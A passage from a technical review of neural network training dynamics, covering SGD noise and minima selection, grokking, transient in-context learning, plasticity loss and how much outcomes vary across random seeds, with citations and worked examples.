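where L is the average loss and D is an effective diffusion rate that depends on λ and d_s. (This leaves out a constant that they set to 1.) The probability of m training examples is e^(−mL), so raising the distribution to the power mD and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. On this theory, SGD samples something like the posterior at a different temperature, and the temperature depends on how easily it can move.

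They tested the idea on small networks that separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. SGD put more of its solutions in one cluster than an approximate posterior did, and the correction removed nearly all of the difference. However, they chose the length scale in D by comparing how well the theory fit SGD's solutions at different values. They also estimated the posterior with a method that takes noisy gradient steps, which may itself have trouble moving between distant regions.

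The derivation assumes large batches, a suitable learning rate and the existence of a steady state. It also assumes that the early phase of training doesn't affect that state. This last assumption fails for weight space as a whole in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where 350 passes through the correctly labelled data did not erase the effect of the bad start. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe their steady state as local, which makes the two results compatible. But a local result can't be used to predict how many runs enter each region.

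### How noise moves a run, and why it stops

A training run can also move from one valley of the loss landscape to another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how long this continues. They trained networks on handwritten digits and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they continued training with the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise that comes from using random batches, so the weights moved to the bottom of the valley they were already in.

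Training continued from early checkpoints led to sharper solutions with higher test loss, and training continued from later ones led to flatter solutions. After a certain time, all the continuations made mistakes on nearly the same test images, which suggests that the run had settled in one valley. In most settings, this happened no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which both increase noise, delayed the settling and led to flatter solutions.

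Test accuracy varied little on this easy task, so the effect on generalisation was modest. Part of the rise in flatness came from rescaling ReLU layers, which doesn't change the function the network computes. Yang and colleagues argue that this rescaling affected all the continuations similarly and so doesn't explain the difference between early and late checkpoints.

The proposed explanation for freezing uses a model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. In this model, the noise is stronger where the curvature is higher, so a run leaves the sharp valley more easily than the flat one. As training continues, both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise, and the barrier between them grows. Hopping between the valleys slows and then stops. The final share of runs in each valley reflects the relative rates of hopping in each direction shortly before hopping stopped.

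Because hopping slows down, extra training time may not help a run to escape. Suppose that a run leaves its valley at the rate r₀e^(−t/τ), where r₀ is the starting rate and τ is the time over which it fades. The chance that the run never leaves, however long training lasts, is

e^(−r₀τ)

About 90% of runs stay in the first valley they enter if r₀τ is 0.1, so the path determines the outcome. If r₀τ is 5, fewer than 1% stay throughout, and the first valley matters much less.

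SGD can stay confined near one solution even when no barrier in the loss separates it from the others. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes a proof that in sufficiently large networks of a common type, including ReLU networks, all the global minima lie in one connected region. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found a reason why SGD doesn't move freely between solutions joined by paths of low loss. On paths between separately trained image classifiers, the loss stayed low but the curvature rose sharply towards the middle.

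Noise pushes a training run away from a narrow passage even if the loss is constant along the passage floor. With uniform noise, the width available to the run in a steep direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, so quadrupling the curvature halves the width. If the curvature in 20 directions is four times higher in the passage than in the basins at its ends, the passage has about a million times less volume than the basins. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic barrier.

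To observe the effect, they placed networks partway along a path and let SGD move them only along it. The networks drifted back towards the nearer end, in one case even though the loss rose. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise causes it. The restriction was necessary because ordinary SGD left the path, so the experiment measures a force along chosen paths, not the route of a normal run.

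### Does SGD seek flat solutions?

Noise doesn't always lead SGD to the flattest solution. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks in which infinitely many weight settings compute the correct function. It builds on earlier work showing that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises the loss plus a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. Among equally good solutions, this penalty favours the one whose gradients vary least between batches.

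A network with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs shows how this can differ from flatness. Let a be the weight into the hidden neuron and b₁ and b₂ the weights out of it. The input has variance 1, the correct outputs are x and 0, and so every solution has ab₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. If the label noise on the two outputs has variances v₁ and v₂, the gradients vary by

a²(v₁ + v₂) + v₁/a²

while the sharpness, measured as the sum of the curvatures, is

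2a² + 1/a²

When v₁ and v₂ are equal, the same value of a minimises both the variation in the gradients and the sharpness, so SGD is biased towards the flattest solution. When v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 99, the gradients vary least at a² = 0.1, where the sharpness is 10.2, compared with a minimum of about 2.8.

Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their model, SGD favours the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. Otherwise, SGD can favour an arbitrarily sharp one. In experiments with several kinds of nonlinear network, including transformers, more uneven label noise also produced sharper solutions. Switching from SGD to full-batch training stopped the rise in sharpness, which supports their claim that batch noise caused it.

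This fits Yang and colleagues' findings if SGD tends to move towards weaker gradient noise. In their two-valley model, flatter valleys have less noise, but in Xu and colleagues' model, uneven labels break the connection between noise and curvature.

### Equilibrium within a basin, history between basins

Xu and colleagues also found that the final sharpness doesn't depend on the starting weights, provided that training reaches a global minimum, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment the effect of the starting weights persisted to the end. The results may differ because all the solutions in the linear model compute the same function, and SGD can move from one to another without raising the loss, whereas the image classifiers had to learn a different function. Plain SGD found a nearby solution that fitted the new labels with little change.

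The weights can therefore reach equilibrium within a basin while the path determines which basin they end up in, but only if they explore a basin much faster than they leave it. A static account could then predict properties such as sharpness inside the basin, while the share of runs in each basin would depend on how often runs enter it and how much they move between basins before hopping stops. This separation of timescales is explicit in Yang and colleagues' two-valley model.

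Real networks may not reach equilibrium even within a basin. Gradient noise can vanish in degenerate directions, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured a tiny exponent for ResNet18, which means that its weights had almost stopped spreading. A loss curve can be flat either because the run has explored its basin or because it has stopped moving.

The boundaries of a basin also depend on the training method. A run that stays in a region during full-batch training may leave it when small batches add noise, or when momentum lengthens the steps, as it did for the networks that had memorised random labels.

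## Can training replace the solution it found first?

Training can replace a network's first solution with a better one that takes longer to build. This can happen even after the network fits all its training examples, when those examples do little to change it further. Alethea Power and colleagues reported a case in 2022. They trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks, and some networks suddenly began to answer new examples correctly long after memorising the training examples. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

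### From a lookup table to trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes before and after the change. They trained a one-layer transformer on the task that Furman discusses, adding two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. Every training step used all the training pairs, so noise from random batches can't explain how the network left its first solution.

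The finished network represents each number a by cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a), where w_k = 2πk/113. It combines these values for a and b using trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w_k(a + b − c))

At a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1, barely above the best wrong answer at cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. Removing any of the five from the network's output made its loss much higher, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

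Nanda and colleagues then re-examined the training run using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network can fit the pairs by memorisation alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
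|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The trigonometric circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data, each a single step here) before the network's performance on new pairs improved. The memorised part was still adding wrong scores on those pairs, so performance stayed poor until that part shrank, then jumped. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup.

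These measures explain the jump but couldn't have been used to predict it, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as typical of such measures.

### Why the memorised part gives way

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces strong outputs from small weights. On its account, grokking happens when a network can learn both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

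A short calculation shows why training can then go downhill from one circuit to the other. Let m and g be the strengths of the memorising and generalising circuits. Both give the right answer on the training examples, so the loss on those examples depends only on m + g. Suppose that the circuits use separate weights in a two-layer network. Doubling all of a circuit's weights quadruples its output, so its squared weights grow in proportion to its strength, and the penalty is proportional to

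4m + g

if the memorising circuit needs four times as much squared weight for the same strength. With a total strength of 10, this falls steadily from 40 to 10 as strength shifts from m to g. The training loss on the data doesn't change at all along the way, and every small shift is a useful step because the full loss includes the penalty.

In a three-layer network, the squared weights grow as the strength to the power ⅔, which is steep near zero. In the same example, the penalty therefore first rises by about 0.5%, until the generalising circuit has 1.5% of the total strength, and then falls. The generalising circuit can still form, because both circuits strengthen while the network is fitting its training examples, and this may take the slower one past the rise.

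Varma and colleagues built a toy model in which each circuit's strength is a product of two factors, so a circuit with a small starting value grows slowly, as in the earlier product example. The model showed grokking when the generalising circuit was slower and more efficient. When both circuits were equally fast, the loss on new examples fell without a delay. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, the loss on new examples never fell.

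A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra example it stores, while a generalising circuit doesn't. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising would be more efficient below some critical dataset size. To test this, they trained networks to do modular addition perfectly using all the pairs, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as their theory predicts.

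Ungrokking is hard to explain on a strong version of the kinetic account. The network already had a better solution that fit every example in the subset, yet further training replaced it with memorisation. In this task, the final solution depends largely on a static quantity, the size of the weights needed to fit the data, while the route training takes explains the delay.

Even so, the delay can determine what a training run of realistic length produces. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, near the critical dataset size. At least six ended with middling accuracy, as if the two circuits were evenly matched, and many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

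### How much depends on weight decay?

The optimiser in these experiments, AdamW, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If nothing opposes the decay, the weights shrink by a factor of e in about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 1,000 steps at Nanda and colleagues' settings. With weaker decay, training should therefore take longer to replace the first solution.

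*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a test of this on modular arithmetic, with ten runs at each weight decay strength. Every run grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1, and those at 1 grokked about six times sooner than those at 0.1. No run grokked at 0.01 or below, only three did at 2, and none did at 5. The runs with the weakest decay may have stopped too early, since the delay at 0.001 should be about a hundred times longer than at 0.1.

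*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tested this more directly by freezing either the overall size of the weights or the weight decay. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. The sample is small, but the result is good evidence that shrinking weights caused the change in that setting.

Weight decay isn't the only possible cause, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without some form of regularisation, but other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a statistical model in which the delay persists without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself is biased towards the generalising circuit, so removing weight decay slows the change but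 doesn't always prevent it.

### Can a shallow circuit turn into a general one?

A downhill route between two existing circuits doesn't explain how the second one appears. Readers argued about this after Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that gradient descent prefers general circuits. One reader compared a trained network to a piece of metal made of many small crystals. A single large crystal would have less energy, but the metal doesn't turn into one even over geological time, because atoms would first have to leave stable positions. Similarly, removing a shallow circuit would lower the network's accuracy. The same reader couldn't see how to change a multiplier made of a cascade of adders into one that uses Karatsuba's method, a faster algorithm, without passing through an intermediate version that works worse than either.

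The reply was that a network with very many weights will almost always have some direction that lowers the loss. If it is large enough to hold both methods, its output can be

p·(first method) + (1 − p)·(second method)

and p can go gradually from 1 to 0. Both methods give the right answer, so every mixture does too. The critic answered that this only prunes a network that already contains both methods. It doesn't turn one into the other. Counting directions is also unreliable after training, because the weights have adapted to one another. In a memory chip with millions of connections, for example, changing any single connection does harm even if rearranging many at once would help.

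Nanda and colleagues' measurements support parts of both positions. The lookup table and the trigonometric circuit coexisted for thousands of epochs, and the network moved from one to the other without a rise in training loss that would suggest a barrier. But the network needed enough capacity for both, because it built the trigonometric circuit alongside the lookup table and then removed the table, rather than converting one into the other.

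A network that has memorised its data makes very small errors on it, so the gradient that builds the second circuit still needs explaining. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) offers an explanation for a class of networks trained with squared error. Weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, and proportionally more of this error remains in the patterns that the network's current features fit least easily. The remaining error keeps driving the network to learn new features after it has classified every training example correctly. In tests on modular addition over a grid of 84 by 90 settings, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), as the theory predicts, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay.

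### An ability that appears and then fades

Training can also replace a general solution with a narrower one. In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples in its input to do a new task without changing its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. In every sequence, some of the eight images showed the same character as the last one, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the matching examples or memorise each character's label.

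The team separated these strategies by testing the networks on sequences with new, randomly assigned labels, where only in-context learning works. Accuracy on these sequences rose and then fell over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Making the network deeper didn't preserve the ability, but a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to, at least while the runs lasted. This suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels does. Varma and colleagues think circuit efficiency explains both this result and grokking.

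In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the fading was slower when the data had many kinds of token, and also when it had a skewed mix of common and rare ones. The data for large language models has both properties, which might delay the fading there too, but Singh and colleagues didn't test those models.

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a two-layer network that went through the same change. The later strategy was a hybrid. The network had memorised which label belongs to each character, but it gave that label only if it could copy it from the context.

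Both strategies used the same second layer. The researchers replaced the second layer in checkpoints from throughout training with the one from the end of training. For checkpoints after the initial jump in performance, this made little difference to the network's behaviour. The strategy changed because attention heads in the first layer stopped carrying information from each image to its label. This is closer than grokking to converting one circuit into another, because the network reused much of the old circuit in the new one.

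The shared layer also helped in-context learning to form. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer that the ordinary run had ended with. That layer might have helped because of the earlier period of in-context learning in that run, so they also tried second layers from a network trained only on data that the hybrid strategy could solve. Layers taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences worked, but earlier and later ones didn't.

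If the hybrid strategy had fully formed before the switch to the ordinary data, in-context learning never appeared. If the switch came at an earlier checkpoint, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded. The hybrid strategy prevailed in both cases, but the network's history determined which strategies it went through.

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a small mathematical model. Once the shared parts are in place, and with each strategy reduced to a single number, its loss can be written as

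L = ((1 − a)² + μ)(1 − d)² + α·a²d²

where a is the strength of in-context learning and d is the strength of the hybrid. The last term makes it costly to have both. The number μ measures how much loss remains when in-context learning is perfect. With μ and α both 0.1, the loss is 0.1 at a = 1 and d = 0. It falls to 0.05 as d rises to ½, and from there lowering a reduces it further, until it reaches zero at a = 0 and d = 1. The network can therefore switch strategies without crossing a barrier. If μ is zero, the loss is already zero at a = 1 and d = 0, so nothing favours a switch.

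From this, the researchers predicted that in-context learning would last if the context included an exact copy of the final image, which should make matching easier and leave less loss for the hybrid to remove. When they tested this, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

### Learning two solutions to one task

A network may learn a second solution without replacing the first. Vaintrob and Panickssery, who proposed the low-hanging fruit argument, tested this in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. They combined images of handwritten digits with ten background patterns so that the digit and the pattern in each image always had the same label. Either one was enough to classify the image. The network learned to use both, at comparable rates.

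Learning the second feature still helps because it can identify images that the first one misses. Suppose that each feature identifies 90% of the images with certainty and leaves the network guessing among ten labels on the rest, and that the two features fail independently. With one feature, the average loss is 0.1·ln 10, or about 0.23. With both, the network has to guess on only 1% of the images, and the loss is about 0.023. In the actual network, moving the weights in a direction that preserved one feature and disabled the other also raised the loss.

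Vaintrob and Panickssery found what they call sloped canyons some distance from the minimum. They had expected to find directions in which the network could lose one feature without increasing the loss. In each canyon the network relies on one feature, and the floor slopes down towards a basin where the network uses both. If the floor were flat, SGD could stop after learning the first feature.

Vaintrob and Panickssery also watched a network learn modular addition, where each frequency can act as a small circuit that provides some information by itself. The circuits formed one after another, but often two or three appeared at or near the same time. Such clusters should be unlikely in a purely greedy search, which would find each circuit at a random time, independently of the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because independent events sometimes fall close together and they did no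 statistical analysis. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network give one reason to expect clusters, since each rules out wrong answers that the others leave open.

### When a network can no longer learn

In all these cases, a slope led from the old solution towards the new one. Networks that learn many tasks in a row can lose such slopes, a problem known as loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures plasticity by whether a model that has trained for a long time can still improve on a new task within a fixed amount of training. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, because a network that can no longer learn new tasks may still do well on old ones.

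*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can't fit the new data from those that fit it but generalise badly. Liu and colleagues' classifiers, which had first memorised random labels, had the second problem. One suspected cause is weight growth. If a network rescales a layer's output to a fixed size, doubling the layer's weights halves their gradient, so each SGD step changes the weights a quarter as much relative to their size.

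Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, describe a more complete kind of trap. They study two types of invariant manifolds, like those in Zhang, Saxe and Latham's theory of learning in stages, that exist regardless of the task. The first contains frozen neurons, such as a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input and so gets no gradient. The second contains cloned neurons, which always respond identically and so have no differences for training to amplify. They proved that cloning can persist even when individual weights differ, provided that certain sums of weights match.

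To test this, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network, copied its neurons to make a wider one that behaved identically, and continued training. With either SGD or Adam, the copies stayed identical to each other, so the extra width added nothing. Adding noise to the gradient made the copies diverge, and in simple networks a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start this. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also worked. The copies in vision transformers diverged too, but not by much.

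SGD's batch noise can't separate the two clones because every batch gives both the same gradient, so the noise-driven escape discussed earlier doesn't help here. Joudaki and colleagues note that weight decay may be an exception, since it can break some symmetries. It can bring a saturated tanh neuron back into its responsive range by shrinking the neuron's incoming weights. But a ReLU neuron that is off for every input stays off if weight decay shrinks its weights and bias in proportion, because its total input remains negative.

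The theorem applies to weights exactly on a manifold, but ordinary training may only come close to one. Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network on a sequence of 40 image-classification tasks. As training accuracy fell, more neurons became inactive or duplicated others. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that these neurons caused the decline. They also argue that compressing features into fewer dimensions, which often helps a network generalise on one task, pushes it towards the traps. However, counting dimensions doesn't reliably show whether a network can still learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) gives counterexamples where two common measures of this kind fail.

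The damage is at least partly reversible. In another experiment by Joudaki and colleagues, a network trained with SGD on a changing target got steadily worse over 2.5 million examples. It recovered after they switched to continual backpropagation, a method that keeps adding randomness during training. They leave open whether a recovered network can find solutions as good as one starting from fresh random weights.

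The tests may also exaggerate the problem, because most change the task abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks keep more of their ability to learn when training moves gradually from one task to the next.

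## Do different training runs end in different places?

If the path of training decides the endpoint, two runs that differ only in their random seed might end in different places. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting networks may differ in their final weights, in the mechanism they use to compute answers, or in their behavior on new data. Two networks can have very different weights but use the same mechanism. They can also use different mechanisms and still agree on every input that anyone tests.

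Agreement between runs is consistent with the kinetic account, because every run may take the same route. In the earlier chemistry example, every flask at room temperature yields mainly the faster-forming product because the reaction is under kinetic control. Similarly, deep linear networks that start from small weights learn their modes in much the same order whatever the seed, so their runs tend to stop at similar solutions.

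Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous, because it can occur even when the training path plays no part. If the posterior gave one kind of solution a probability of 60% and another 40%, a perfect Bayesian sampler would return different solutions for different seeds. A better test changes the training path for every run but keeps the data and the loss the same, for example by reordering the examples or switching to a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Seed studies measure only how much the small random differences in ordinary training matter.

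### Barriers and relabelled neurons

A common way to compare two trained networks is to walk in a straight line from one to the other. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the barrier on this line as

max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights, E is the error rate and α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected.

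A barrier can appear even between networks that compute the same function. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of x if one outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the results. Swapping the neurons gives a second network with different weights and the same output. Halfway between the two sets of weights, each neuron has an incoming weight of ½(1 − 1) = 0, so the network outputs zero for every x. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10^1166 possible orderings, and nothing makes separate runs settle on the same one. Distances and barriers between raw weights therefore exaggerate how different two solutions are, unless researchers first reorder the neurons to match.

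Frankle and colleagues used barriers to find out when a run's destination becomes fixed. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random distortions of the images. When they made the copies at the start, only the smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, ended without a barrier. For the others, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. But copies of ResNet-20 made after 3% of training ended linearly connected, as did copies of VGG-16 made after 1.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, this took 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. (They ignored barriers below two percentage points.)

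Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full-length run after each split. The results barely changed. A short early stretch of training therefore determines which linearly connected region these networks end in. Networks in different regions may still compute the same function. Copies that share an early stretch may lack a barrier partly because their neurons already had the same roles when they were split, and Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of low error to join all these networks, including those in different regions.

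Their experiments on sparse networks link early training to final accuracy. They kept 16.8% of ResNet-20's weights and retrained them. The sparse network's accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below the full network's when they reset the kept weights to their starting values, but matched it when they reset them to values from slightly later in training. The procedure makes a new choice of which weights to keep for each reset point, so the reset values may not explain the whole difference.

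### The same test accuracy with different rules

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the clustered text classifiers that Saphra described in her essay. All began as the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial random weights of the last layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but some treated shared words as proof that one sentence followed from the other. Such a model would conclude from "The nurse called the doctor" that the doctor called the nurse.

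The team compared the five models that resisted this shortcut best with the five that resisted it worst. Straight lines of low loss connected most models within each group, while barriers of higher loss tended to separate the groups. Differences in neuron ordering probably don't explain these barriers, because all the runs inherited the same ordering from BERT, and random reordering wouldn't produce barriers that line up with behaviour. Sharpness, the static property most often linked to generalisation, was a poor predictor of which models used the shortcut, and a model's cluster was a much better one.

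Models in the better cluster, however, tended to rely on a shortcut too, accepting any grammatical phrase from the first sentence as a conclusion. The two clusters also differed somewhat on ordinary test sentences. When Juneja and colleagues averaged the weights of two word-matching models, the averaged model often had a lower loss on the trick sentences than either original, so the worse cluster's basin contained better solutions than the ones SGD had found there.

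These models shared a long pretraining run and its data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can't swim can run", the grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?". A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?". Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also practised copying statements. To control which rule the data favoured, the researchers varied whether these statements contained a clause that interrupts the main sentence, such as "that can't swim".

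All 50 seeds reached 100% on ordinary test questions with every training mixture. When no copied statements had interrupting clauses, none of the seeds learned the grammatical rule. They strongly favoured it when every copied statement had one. With some mixtures in between, the outcome varied by seed. Every run whose behaviour had settled followed one rule completely, scoring either 0% or 100% on questions that separate the rules. Other runs kept swinging between the rules while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect, so their final behaviour depends partly on when training stops.

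The outcome also depended on how many distinct sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. With fewer than 5, the models memorised the structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, it reliably settled on the grammatical rule.

In this task, the data usually determine which rule a network learns, and the seed matters mainly when the data support both rules. A static account can accommodate this. Predicting sentences with interrupting clauses requires some grasp of grammatical structure, which may make the grammatical rule easy to add, and a mixed dataset might leave the two rules with similar posterior probabilities. The runs that swing between rules are also evidence against the idea that a network always gets stuck on the first rule it finds.

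### One model size, two groups of outcomes

Differences between random seeds can make a skill seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If 30% of runs learn the skill at one size and 70% at the next, someone who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed. They may then conclude that the skill requires the larger size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern by training transformers from 200 random seeds at each of several sizes. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two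 layers and three. The two groups also appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so a strict pass mark didn't create them. Networks with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were, so some capacity is necessary, but well above that minimum the outcome still depended on the seed.

Retraining large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 models and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 10% questions in the mixture, 80 versions of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The 1.5-billion-weight versions all scored around 25% or higher. The split mostly reflects whether a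 model learned to answer in the right format. The versions also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show how much complete training runs would vary. But the training losses of the same 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, which shows how such variation could go unnoticed.

Training runs of a larger network can differ more than runs of a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on the question task with a mixture that mostly favoured the grammatical rule. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the questions that separate the rules, because few of them applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra capacity let each run follow one rule consistently, so the runs differed more.

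### Where runs agree

The clearest case of networks with different weights but almost the same behaviour is in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026). Konda trained 50 two-layer transformers from different seeds to classify elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, as rank 0 or rank 1 from 128 numbers derived from each curve. Konda measured the barrier between two networks as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the straight line between their weights, without reordering any neurons. Across the 1,225 pairs, the barrier ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 and averaged 0.556. Accuracy on a typical line therefore fell to about 44%, no better than guessing between two classes of nearly equal size. Yet the networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of test curves on average.

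Some of this agreement follows from the networks' high accuracy. Each was right about 99.1% of the time, so any two must agree on at least 98.2% of the curves. But they disagreed on only 0.8%, which means that slightly more than half of one network's mistakes recur in another's. Konda also found similarities inside the networks. In the first layer, 198 of the 200 attention heads attended more to prime-numbered positions than to the others, which fits the mathematics, because the values at prime positions determine the rest. But attention is weak evidence of how a network computes its answer. In the network that Konda examined most closely, position 11 received some of the most attention but had little effect on the answer.

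Konda's test curves all came from the same collection as the training curves. The networks may well have learned the same function, but their agreement on familiar data doesn't show how they would behave on very different curves. In Qin and colleagues' grammar task, networks with opposite rules also agreed on every ordinary test question and differed only on specially built ones.

*PolyPythias* (2025) provides language model training runs with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. It compared task performance, internal representations and weights, and found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that found high-level mechanisms were also consistent across checkpoints and model sizes. They caution that the tools for comparing mechanisms can themselves give different results with different seeds. Sparse autoencoders,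 which researchers use to split a network's internal signals into separate features, can find different features when they start from different random weights.

Models from different developers also learn skills in a similar order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 small tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as putting a word in capitals, and others combined two or more operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. Across 45 pairs of models from four families, the rank correlation between these orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even though the families were trained on different data. The models learned copying first and multi-step tasks late. Earlier work they cite also found that different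 architectures learn grammatical skills in a consistent order.

This agreement depends on the fixed pass mark. The correlations fell substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. With the fixed mark, all the tasks that a model never mastered also tie for last place, which makes two models that fail the same tasks look more alike.

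In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. This supports the idea that networks build complex skills from simpler ones, but we would expect a similar result even if learning one skill didn't help a network learn the other. A model that gets each of two operations right 80% of the time, independently, gets the combination right only 64% of the time, so it reaches a given accuracy threshold later on the combined task.

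A shared order of learning fits the kinetic account, since runs that learn in a similar order should reach similar endpoints. A static account also predicts similar endpoints, so finding them can't show which account is right.

### Changing the route for every run

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares several orderings of the training data in language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. One ordering, based on the variety of verbs, improved accuracy on one type of question construction by about nine percentage points on average and on causative verbs by four or five. Most other grammatical abilities changed little, and an ordering based on the age at which people learn words had no consistent effect. The gain on the question construction was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million weights. On this evidence, the order of the data can affect particular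 skills, but the effect may fade as models grow.

A larger change in early training can have longer-lasting effects. Cheng and colleagues trained one transformer on formal logic before ordinary text and compared it with one that skipped the logic. After 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, the two models' middle layers still represented the same passages noticeably differently. The researchers used a similarity measure that ignores the order of the neurons, so reordering can't explain the difference. The logic-trained model also kept its accuracy better when they removed many of its weights.

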